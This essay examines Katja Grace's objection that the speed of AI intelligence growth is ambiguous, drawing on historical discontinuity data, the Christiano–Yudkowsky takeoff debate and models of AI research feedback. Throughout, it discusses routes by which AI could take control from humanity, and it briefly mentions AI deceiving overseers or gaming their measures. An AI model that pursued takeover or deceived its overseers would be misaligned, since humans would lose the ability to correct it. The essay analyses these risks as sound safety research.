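# Katja Grace's objection that the speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous

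## The objection and the argument it answers

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published on 31 August 2022, lists many gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably destroy humanity or take control of its future. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could hold.) One of her objections is headed "Speed of intelligence growth is ambiguous". Many people who expect a catastrophe assume that AI will far surpass human ability soon after matching it. Grace replied that she knew of no strong reason to expect this.

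Grace runs AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. She described its method in a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI and Whether the X-Risk Case Holds Up*. The project was then part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, but worked largely independently of it. Its big questions include when AI will be able to do drastic things, and whether the change will be abrupt or gradual. Those questions are hard to answer directly, so the project mostly researches easier ones that bear on them, such as how fast cotton gins improved and whether Eli Whitney's was a leap or much like earlier ones. If technologies rarely improve in leaps, that is some reason to expect that AI won't either.

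The essay is more tentative than its title. Grace was trying out arguments on readers before writing reference pages for AI Impacts, and she warned that the essay was "not an exhaustive literature review". She planned to read other people's arguments later. She used "gap" to mean a place where she did not know what the argument was supposed to say. Someone might be able to fill it, or might already have done so in a text she had not read.

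### The basic case

Grace assembled the argument she criticises from her reading and from conversations with people who worry about AI. She uses "superhuman" to mean somewhat more capable than the most capable human, which is less than the word may suggest.

The argument has three steps. The first is the claim that any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it works to bring about particular outcomes. Goal-directed systems are commercially useful, training may produce them even when nobody intends it, and there are theoretical reasons to think that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently. The second is the claim that the outcomes these systems pursue will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Most goals give whoever holds them a reason to want control of everything, and nobody has a reliable way to give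 an AI the goals they have chosen. A bad goal can also be useful for a while. An AI that only maximises a company's revenue might serve the company well until it can pursue revenue at society's expense. The third is the claim that AI systems with bad goals, in the numbers likely to exist, would be able to take control of the future from humans.

Speed comes up in this last step. Grace gives two routes to the loss of control, and either is enough for the step to hold. On the rapid route, AI destroys humanity quickly. It might have extraordinary skill at designing technology or at scheming, or gain such skill in an intelligence explosion, a cycle of self-improvement that quickly takes AI far beyond human ability. On the gradual route, AI systems gain power and resources more easily than people do, on average, because they are more intelligent, and they eventually control the future.

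The rapid route does not always require intelligence to grow quickly. Grace's outline allows that minds only mildly better than ours may be able to come up with highly destructive ideas. In that case, an AI that had taken thirty years to slightly exceed human level could still do its damage in a week. Her objection is about growth, so it bears on the version of the rapid route in which AI becomes overwhelmingly capable soon after it matches people.

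### What Grace objects to

Grace starts from the presumption that AI rapidly destroying the world is unlikely on its face, because no entity has ever done so. A commenter on the essay replied that small competent groups could probably already cause mass death through disease if they tried, and that since no such campaign is under way, hardly anyone competent can be trying. If so, the lack of successes is little evidence that it is difficult. This seems right, and it makes the presumption weaker than Grace's wording implies. But it gives no reason to expect fast growth, which is what she looks for next.

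She considers two arguments for fast growth. The first is that intelligent AI will make more intelligent AI, and the loop will repeat until the result is very intelligent. She answers that technology has long helped to improve technology, and that such feedback loops run at very different speeds, so a confident forecast of doom needs evidence that this one is fast. The second is that human brains differ only slightly from those of other apes, yet humans achieve enormously more, so any step past human level might make AI unimaginably capable. She answers that the small differences may have mattered because they helped humans communicate, and that AI researchers won't necessarily discover whatever mattered at the same point in their own work. At AI Impacts in 2018, she had compiled a longer list of arguments for fast growth, none of which seemed very compelling to her.

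Most entries in the essay end by describing how the world might look if the gap matters. In this entry's version, AI systems at some point perform at around human level on various tasks and contribute to AI research, along with everything else. Their help speeds up progress to an extent familiar from other technologies that feed back into their own improvement, but does not produce a superintelligent system "in minutes".

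The two halves of that picture require very different amounts of evidence. Hardly any is needed to doubt that superintelligence will arrive within minutes, and a loop that took eighteen months would be consistent with that doubt. But eighteen months would still be nothing like the familiar pace at which better machine tools lead to better machine tools. Evidence about the speed of AI research has to be judged against the more demanding claim, that the pace will be familiar.

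Grace says that the evidence for very fast growth around human level is missing, or at least that she has not seen it, though she hears good arguments might exist. She is objecting to confidence in an explosion. She does not claim that growth will be slow, and nothing in the entry shows that an explosion won't happen. She takes a similar position in the essay's conclusion, where she writes that enough of the uncertainties might resolve in dangerous directions to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", but that she does not see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

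### Jumps and fast growth

The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. Writers on the subject disagree about whether it will be fast or slow, and about where to draw the line between the two. One participant in the debate over Grace's essay, who was sceptical of a fast takeoff, drew it at about six months. The same participant was still quite worried that society might fail to adapt even to years of gradual progress with clear warning signs.

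A takeoff could be fast in two ways. Suppose some measure of AI ability has doubled every year for a long time, and then a new design multiplies it by 32 overnight. That is five years of progress in one step. AI Impacts calls this a discontinuity, meaning a single advance that puts a measure many years ahead of its past trend. Suppose instead that the doubling time shrinks from a year to a month. After five months the measure has also risen 32-fold, but through five successive systems, each twice as good as the one before. After a year it has risen about 4,000-fold without a jump.

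Grace's comparison with apes, if it worked, would support a jump, in which a small change in design produces a very different level of ability. Her feedback loop argument supports fast growth that may be perfectly continuous. Evidence against one argument is therefore weak evidence against the other. Even if the historical record contains few jumps, AI research might still accelerate smoothly to a very fast pace. Similarly, a single insight might still greatly increase ability if the feedback loop were shown to be slow.

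The difference between a jump and fast continuous growth also matters for safety. Before a jump, no system exists that is almost as capable as the dangerous one, so there is nothing to learn from. Fast continuous growth provides such systems, with perhaps a few weeks to study each. Policy can also turn continuous growth into a jump. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace described a worry she had heard about proposals to pause the training of large models: if hardware keeps getting cheaper during the pause, a lab that skips a model doesn't slow the underlying progress, and the next model it builds is a bigger step.

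### Whether the case needs speed

The last step of the basic case holds if either route works, so doubts about the rapid route do not rule out the gradual one. Jenner and Treutlein build on this in the most direct reply to the essay, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (October 2022). They argue that a slightly different form of the argument closes most of the gaps she identifies. They drop the question of what a "somewhat" superhuman AI could do, and say instead that people will keep building more capable systems, which will sooner or later be able to disempower humanity.

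They expect this because people want things that are hard to get. Some goals, such as preventing all diseases, are difficult in themselves, and others get harder through competition. If one party uses AI to place its election advertisements, the other party needs an AI that can beat that one. On this view, people will sooner or later want AI to do something harder than overpowering humanity, and will build systems that can do it.

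Jenner and Treutlein agree that nobody will knowingly build a system that leads to disaster, but they see two ways people could do so unknowingly. Outcomes might worsen too slowly for people to notice. Or the methods for aligning AI might work well up to some level of ability and then fail quite suddenly, when it is too late to fix them. In both cases, the usual cycle of building something, finding its faults and fixing them no longer works. They think this will quite likely happen too soon, but say that reasonable people may disagree.

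None of this requires a fast takeoff, but speed can still matter. They conclude that catastrophe will probably come eventually if AI develops without big advances in alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. Such advances take time, and a takeoff of thirty years leaves more of it than one of six months. Speed could therefore greatly affect the actual risk even if their conclusion is true.

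In the discussion beneath the reply, a commenter objected that the level of ability an AI needs for a takeover will rise, since humanity will get better at controlling AI and can use some AI systems to keep others in check. The commenter drew a comparison with soldiers. A force of 168 Spaniards began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and with modern weapons a far smaller one could probably do the same, yet no single soldier today can seize even a small city, because everyone else has modern weapons too. One of the reply's two authors answered that AI would probably improve much faster than people improve at dealing with it. That may be true, but it is a claim about relative speed and needs the same sort of evidence that Grace found missing.

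The same author explained why the probability of a fast takeoff matters. In one hopeful picture, AI systems keep working within human institutions indefinitely, as employees and companies do, because they benefit from doing so. A fast takeoff would very probably end that arrangement, since AI could outgrow the institutions before they adapted. If the probability of a fast takeoff is p, the hopeful picture has a probability of at most about 1 − p, which falls from 80 percent to 10 percent as p rises from 0.2 to 0.9. The author then conceded Grace's main point, that there is no airtight argument that p is close to 1. For a compact case, the author would rely on the gradual route, in which humans nominally own the economy but find it increasingly hard to get what they want from it, perhaps without noticing for some time.

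The commenter was not sure that this would be worse than the present. People already live among corporations and states that are cleverer than they are and sometimes cheat them, and they are much better off than in the Stone Age. The author thought that such a trend could help people for a while and then harm them. Neither had evidence to settle the question, so much the same objection that Grace raises to the rapid route applies to the gradual one, since the argument for it describes a tendency but gives no measure of its strength.

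Grace makes a version of that charge herself, under another heading of the essay. She argues that what a set of AI systems can do depends on how much thinking they add to the world in total. They probably cannot take over if together they amount to slightly more than one John von Neumann, the famously brilliant mathematician, but they probably can if they match a million human civilisations. A long period in which advanced AI does only a small share of the world's thinking would probably prevent immediate death, and would improve humanity's chances of controlling a slow grab for power. She imagines AI coming to do most of the world's cognitive work over several decades, by which time people have had a lot of practice dealing with its attempts to gain power.

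The speed of growth therefore matters to more of the essay than the one short entry about it. Elsewhere Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann among them, so we should not expect a mind somewhat better than a human one to outdo a whole society. She also notes that humans will have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap. Both points are reassuring for as long as AI stays only somewhat ahead, which could be decades if growth is slow or a few weeks if it is fast.

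One reader concluded that the essay offers good arguments that things will go fine if takeoff is slow, but Grace claims only that the prospects are better. The author who had answered the other comments found no argument in the essay that a slow takeoff makes people safe. Most of the reasons for expecting the cycle of trial and repair to fail still apply at a slow pace: an AI may deceive its overseers, or may learn to produce whatever they measure instead of what they want. Practice with weaker systems helps only if those systems show the faults that stronger ones will have. Another commenter, on Grace's own essay, thought that at either speed the risk is serious but doom is not certain, and was not confident that a slow takeoff is safer.

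Grace's remarks in 2023 were close to that last position. She told Hear This Idea that very fast progress, especially through an intelligence explosion, was "a pretty real concern". She said such an explosion might come and doom humanity, but the more incremental worlds "could go either way", and in those it helps to have more time to notice which systems look risky. She thought part of the danger came from abruptness itself, when one party suddenly gains a great deal of control over the others. None of her counterarguments was conclusive. When she had last worked through the numbers, partly by guesswork, she had put the chance that the world would be destroyed at about 19 percent, and she thought her estimate might have risen since.

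## Evidence from history: jumps in technology and the step from apes to humans

If single inventions have often put a technology a century ahead of its trend, a leap in AI past human ability would not be strange. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for such inventions. Its researchers gathered suggestions from the public and from their own reading, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. They chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

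### How to measure a jump

The method converts each advance into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and only five have passed, so the machine is 95 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts noted every discontinuity of more than ten years and called those of a hundred years or more large. It also judged by eye whether a discontinuity was robust, meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point lay well outside any plausible continuation of it.

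Ten events were both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one such jump. On average, these jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

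Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a discontinuity of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend, and the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

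This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the jumps are measured in years of past progress. In a field that doubles its performance every year, a machine ten years ahead of trend is about a thousand times better than expected, and a tenfold jump equals only a little more than three years of progress. A jump in AI could therefore be large enough to matter and still fall below the ten-year threshold. The Pyramid of Djoser passed that threshold easily because earlier progress was so slow. The tallest structures had taken seven thousand years to grow from five metres to thirteen, and the pyramid stood 62.5 metres high.

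### Nuclear weapons and the Great Eastern

In the thousand or so years before nuclear weapons, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT by weight to about twice. The nuclear bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as its weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the trend.

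The cost of explosive power did not clearly jump with the arrival of nuclear weapons. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if the cost of the Manhattan Project is spread over the nine bombs that existed by 1946, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. These figures are rough, because the lower one for the bomb comes from an anecdote and the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

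AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones, which makes progress on those measures smooth. The wider collection fits this idea, since the 16 trends about product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. But weight mattered in 1945 as well as cost per ton of TNT, because one aircraft could carry the bomb and no aircraft can carry the 20,000 tons of TNT needed to match it.

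The size of the Great Eastern's jump depends on the curve one assumes. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's ship weighed about five times as much as any before it. The researchers had no long record of the largest ships, so they compared it with the Royal Navy's ships of the line and found that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. On an exponential curve, size grows by a constant percentage each year. If that rate is 0.4%, a fivefold increase takes about 400 years.

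The naval ships' percentage growth rate had been rising. Their size roughly followed a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, here the late 1860s. A ship can't be more years ahead of such a curve than remain before that date, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of it. The discontinuities in the naval trends themselves also disappeared when measured against this curve.

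A strong feedback loop in AI can produce the same kind of curve, with enormous growth and no discontinuity. The history of ships also shows that such a curve may not continue. Whatever had driven the trend reached some limit just as growth was becoming very fast. The Great Eastern never filled its holds, ran at a loss for years, and kept its record on many measures for about four decades.

### What the record says about AI

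AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because it picked cases that looked likely to contain jumps. The average trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years. Applied to AI, that implies a chance of around one percent in any given decade. But most of those years belong to long periods in which little happened, and the worry about AI concerns a particular level of ability. Grace puts the chance that a given level of progress arrives in one of these jumps at around 14 percent, which seems the better figure to start from. It is low enough that predicting a leap past human level requires a special argument, but it isn't negligible.

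None of this measures how fast a feedback loop runs. Grace told Filan in the 2021 podcast interview *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* that a strong intelligence explosion would be odd enough that she would not dismiss it just because other technologies rarely jump. The research is relevant to how an explosion might begin. For an explosion to start without warning, AI would itself have to jump from being of little use in AI research to being very useful.

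Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the superconductor of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. The land speed record went from gaining 1.8 miles per hour each year to gaining 164, with no ten-year jump when measured against the whole history. Grace called the link between discontinuities and changes in speed a quick observation that someone should check. If it is real, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress. AI progress could also change pace without a single large jump.

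Critics of this kind of research object that almost anything looks continuous if a historian picks the right variable. One critic asked whether the Aztecs would have seen progress in large ships as continuous. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued over the same point in a written debate about takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said that people will be able to look back on any takeoff and find earlier systems that foreshadowed it. The first nuclear reactor, for example, was almost self-sustaining an hour before it became fully so.

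The objection limits how reassuring the measurements are, but it doesn't make them wrong. A smooth line on a graph helps only if somebody is watching it and knows what it means. A jump on a graph can also matter very little. The first transatlantic cable was more than two thousand years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than about 1,400 words.

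### The 2018 list

Even if jumps are rare, AI might be an exception. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, the 2018 AI Impacts page that Grace's essay refers to, lists eleven reasons to expect a discontinuity near human level and gives an answer to each, but leaves the question open. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The page starts from a base rate that it describes as extremely low, written when the project had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years' progress at the earlier rate. The later count weakens that starting point, but not the answers to the individual arguments.

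Deployment scaling is the argument that developing an advanced AI is hard but copying it is easy, so the first one could very soon become millions. AI Impacts replies that this is true of nearly all software. A new audio player can spread to every computer, but it replaces a slightly worse one that was already there. If the previous AI was nearly as good and already widespread, copying the new one can magnify a jump that has another cause but cannot create one.

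The argument from payoff thresholds is harder to dismiss. Even if boats improve gradually, one will suddenly be able to reach the next island. Similarly, steady progress in AI could lead to a sudden change in what AI can do in the world. The answer, again, is that people invest in what they value. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Makers will then spend up to almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Buyers get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money doesn't jump even though bullet speed does.

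That answer works only if people can see the threshold coming. A few years before nuclear weapons existed, most physicists thought them impossible, and AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that they were discovered after they were already worth building. The answer also applies only to things buyers pay for. One threshold the page mentions is the ability to take over the world, and no market makes progress toward that more gradual.

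The boats also have a real counterpart. Aeroplanes became faster year by year from 1903, but they could not compete for the Atlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. In 1919 one did, crossing at around four times the speed of the fastest liner. Steady progress in speed and range had produced a jump in crossing speed equal to more than three hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone who had followed those trends could have predicted the jump, as Grace observed of the similar case of missiles.

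### Apes and humans

The most familiar argument for treating intelligence as special compares humans with apes. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky wrote that chimpanzees share 95 percent of our DNA, and that the gap between their power and ours "lightly suggests a critical threshold" in general intelligence.

AI Impacts answered that evolution selected for the ability to survive and get on with others in the short term, not for the things humans now excel at. It is unclear that humans are so far ahead of other apes in the abilities evolution selected for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed the same reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that chimpanzees benefit so little from being good at science and technology that it would be unsurprising if simple changes made them much better at both. Evolution also does not select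 traits for their future usefulness, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so he expects the usefulness of AI to grow more steadily.

Grace illustrated the point to Filan with an invented game called "shmess", which is much like chess. After decades of work on chess programs, someone writes a program for shmess, and performance at shmess rises suddenly from nothing. Most of the ability already existed and had only been put to a new use. If programmers had worked on shmess from the beginning, progress would have taken about as long as it did in chess.

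Grace also doubts that individual brains explain human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American who can have drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people worked out and passed on. If the decisive change in our ancestors was better communication, an AI that could communicate as well would only join humans in sharing knowledge, as they already do. This makes the ape comparison weaker evidence for a leap, but some concern remains because Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at using shared knowledge and coordinating with each other.

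Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives a reason why culture might have a threshold. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill is passed on about 1/(1 − p) times before someone gets it wrong. That is 10 times at 90 percent accuracy, 20 at 95 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Steady improvement in individual minds could therefore cause a sudden surge in what a group can accumulate, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI may not still have this threshold ahead of it, since AI systems learn from the written record and their owners can copy them exactly.

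Ngo's other doubt applies better to AI. Christiano assumes that researchers will not overlook a simple and powerful change for long, but the field neglected neural networks for years after a critical book on them appeared. Training also does most of the design work in modern AI, and researchers understand the result poorly. A commenter answered that the designer's skill matters less than what the search selects for, since even a clumsy search produces gradual gains in usefulness if it keeps selecting for usefulness. Ngo thought the whole matter so speculative that it only slightly raised his expectation of a very fast takeoff.

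Past AI progress is a more direct test of the idea that machines pass people quickly because all humans are close together in ability. Chess programs took about fifty years to go from amateur level to better than any human, and Grace and Filan give a figure of 21 years for the computer game StarCraft. Image recognition may have taken only about three years, though good measurements of human performance are lacking. These cases show that the human range can be wide. But the tasks are narrow and human researchers drove the progress, so they don't show how quickly AI would cross that range if AI were doing the research.

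### Christiano and Yudkowsky in debate

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling takes around 23 years. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" in his book *Superintelligence* for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, and "fast" for those lasting minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would fall into Bostrom's middle category.

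Christiano argues for gradual progress on the grounds that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any very powerful AI first, and that the worse version will already transform the world. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky rejected the claim that the worse version would have such a large effect. He argued that an AI with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95 percent of the effect. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the machinery of a human brain but can't travel even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also said that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, broke the trend in performance, although by some counts it added little to existing techniques.

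He did not think that evolution's different aims invalidated the ape comparison either. However it happened, a modest change to a brain that had evolved for an ape's problems produced one that could also design nuclear plants. So designs with that property exist, and AI researchers may come across one. This is a fair point about what is possible, and Christiano's reply does not refute it. But the point leaves open how likely researchers are to find such a design suddenly, and whether weaker but still very useful systems will come first. Yudkowsky himself acknowledged that AI might become general earlier than animals did, while still weaker than humans.

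He also objected to using the economy as the measure, because regulation and slow adoption could keep output on its usual path while AI advanced in the laboratory. He mainly expected growth to stay near 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. If he is right about the delays, Christiano's definition could miss a very rapid advance in AI until it was too late.

Christiano replied that AlphaGo was a poor guide, because rapid gains are easier where people have spent little. He expected the AI industry to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI approached human level. That is plausible, but Grace had listed the relation between effort and jumps as a question still to investigate. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and he expected AI at some point to double the pace of AI research. Another doubling might take six months, and the next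 three. But he thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI for AI research and then suddenly began to.

Yudkowsky thought that even gradual progress could end in a sudden jump, and compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 more on average, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about a thousand and dies out. At 1.001, it tends to keep growing. The comparison shows how a tiny improvement can turn a loop that fades into one that sustains itself, but we can learn much less from it about speed, because growth just above the threshold is only 0.1 percent per generation. A bomb explodes because each generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, while a generation of AI research may take months.

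Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers when its abilities were doubling every ten seconds rather than earlier, when they were doubling every year. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the rate of AI progress well enough to say when this happened. Christiano suggested choosing a task and tracking how fast the computing power needed to do it falls. Yudkowsky agreed that this "would be a cool thing to measure", but did not think it was obviously relevant to anything important.

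## Evidence from growth models: how fast a feedback loop runs

The 2018 AI Impacts list of reasons to expect a sudden leap in AI includes the intelligence explosion. AI Impacts responds that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely move fast enough and far enough to dominate everything around them. But it also names two findings that could make the argument strong: a good reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop in AI, and quantitative models of the loop that suggest very fast growth.

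Several groups have built such models since 2018. The models produce very fast growth for some plausible inputs and slow growth for others. They have made the argument much more precise, but its strength depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured well.

### A simple model of the loop

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom wrote that the rate at which an AI's intelligence improves equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the AI, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of improvement takes. When AI does its own design work, optimisation power rises as the AI improves, but recalcitrance may rise too, because the easy improvements come first. The formula does not determine which rises faster.

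Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reduce this comparison to a single number in Forethought's 2025 paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*. The number, called the returns to research (r), is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a given stock of hardware can do.

They illustrate it with AI researchers who each write one paper a month. At first the hardware can run only one researcher, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The feedback loop keeps running, but progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and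 a half, and progress speeds up. At r = 1, the dividing line between slowing down and speeding up, the number of papers needed doubles each time.

In general, if A is software efficiency, then by the definition of r, doubling A from its current level takes an amount of research proportional to A^(1/r). If hardware is fixed and AI does all the research, the amount of research done per unit of time is proportional to A. The time per doubling is therefore proportional to A^(1/r − 1), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Equivalently, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(1 − 1/r).

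Ten doublings multiply efficiency about a thousandfold. How long they take depends on r and on the length of the first one:

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings if the first takes 12 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 53 years | 4.5 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | 6.3 months |
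| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.3 months |

The same loop operates in every row but runs at different speeds, which illustrates Grace's point. The starting pace can matter more than r. A loop that begins with a one-month doubling and slows down at r = 0.7 reaches a thousandfold increase sooner than one that begins with a twelve-month doubling and speeds up at r = 1.2.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months when they wrote. They guess that full automation of AI research would shorten the doubling time to a month or two, and they use one month for illustration. With that initial doubling time, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in the first year, even at r = 0.7. They compare this very roughly with a year's improvement in the best AI systems at the time, including the gains from more hardware.

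Bostrom's own example accelerates more sharply than any row of the table. According to the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*, intelligence in the example doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The simple model produces the same figures when r is about 4.5.

### Stagnation, explosion and the ground between

One reply to Grace's essay in 2022 argued that any model of the loop ends in stagnation or an explosion, never in ordinary growth at a slightly higher rate. With fixed hardware, this is right in the long run unless r is exactly 1, but the long run can be many years away. If the first doubling takes 12 months, five doublings take 4.7 years at r = 1.05 and 5.4 years at r = 0.95. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and fades in the second, but nobody could tell the two cases apart over those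 five doublings with existing data on software progress.

Growth also can't follow the formula forever. At r = 1.2, the first ten doublings take 6.3 years, and the formula then gives infinitely many more in the next 2.9 years. But r would have to fall well before then, because there is a limit to how good a program can be on a given computer. Eth and Davidson think this limit may be far above human level, since they see no sign that human intelligence is near a maximum, but they don't know how quickly r would fall as programs approach the limit.

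The reply fails altogether if hardware keeps growing, because research effort then grows at the combined rate of hardware and software. When r is below 1, software settles into steady growth at r/(1 − r) times the rate of hardware, rather than stagnating or exploding. At r = 0.7, software grows 2.3 times as fast as hardware, so if computing power doubles every year, software efficiency doubles about every five months. People might also choose to hold growth near the dividing line. Eth and Davidson compare this to the pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, which kept the spread of the virus close to constant for long periods.

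### Estimates of r

The most careful measurements come from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Their best data were 255 measurements of the playing strength of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, taken between 2013 and 2024. They converted strength into efficiency by treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to a doubling of computing power. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day on Stockfish's testing platform. Their best estimate of r was 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

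A simpler method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish, that is 55 percent divided by 23 percent, or 2.4, which is almost three times the careful estimate and on the other side of the dividing line. This method works only when efficiency and effort have both been growing steadily for a long time.

Erdil and his co-authors had just one figure for the speed of progress in each of four other kinds of software. They measured effort by the number of people publishing papers in the field.

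| Kind of software | Efficiency doubled every | Period | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (which test whether logical conditions are compatible) | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

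All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That estimate is also one of the least secure, because Erdil and colleagues inferred the doubling time from a remark in another paper that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, and they assumed that hardware doubles every two years. The figure for reinforcement learning measures the data needed for training, not the computing.

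Computer vision is the closest of these fields to modern AI, but its range is still too wide to answer Grace's objection. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take about 22 years at the bottom of the range and about three years at the top. The true uncertainty is larger, because the range depends on the number of authors being the right measure of effort.

Crowding among researchers weakens the effect of r on the speed of the loop. Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles what they achieve, because they duplicate work and wait for one another. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch, sets r at 1.25 based on these estimates and adds a crowding parameter of 0.4, which means that doubling the research effort raises the pace of progress by only about a third. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 5 percent less time than the last, compared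 with 13 percent in the simple model. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings take 7.9 years instead of 5.8. Eth and Davidson, who leave crowding out of their calculations, expect it to be milder among AI systems, which can copy themselves and share what they know.

Eth and Davidson start with the computer vision estimate of r and raise it twice. Better training methods combined with improvements made after training might double r, and new abilities, which efficiency measures miss, might double it again, bringing their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress happened while hardware was growing quickly, whereas the model holds hardware fixed. With some reluctance, they put the chance of an explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60 percent if people do nothing to prevent it.

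If the first doubling takes one month, values of r from 0.5 to 2 allow ten doublings to take anywhere from 3.3 months to 85 years. The adjustments are also judgements more than measurements. One of the figures they cite in support, an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, comes from dividing growth rates, the shortcut that overstated the result for chess almost threefold. They warn readers to treat this figure with particular caution.

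### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad argues that claims of such rapid growth need very strong evidence, and that the philosophers who make them haven't supplied it. David Chalmers, for instance, argued in 2010 that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent machines, and supported this by comparing the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, cannot show that the pattern will last through many rounds of improvement.

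He expects ideas to become harder to find, as they have in most fields. He notes that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, only by spending far more on research.

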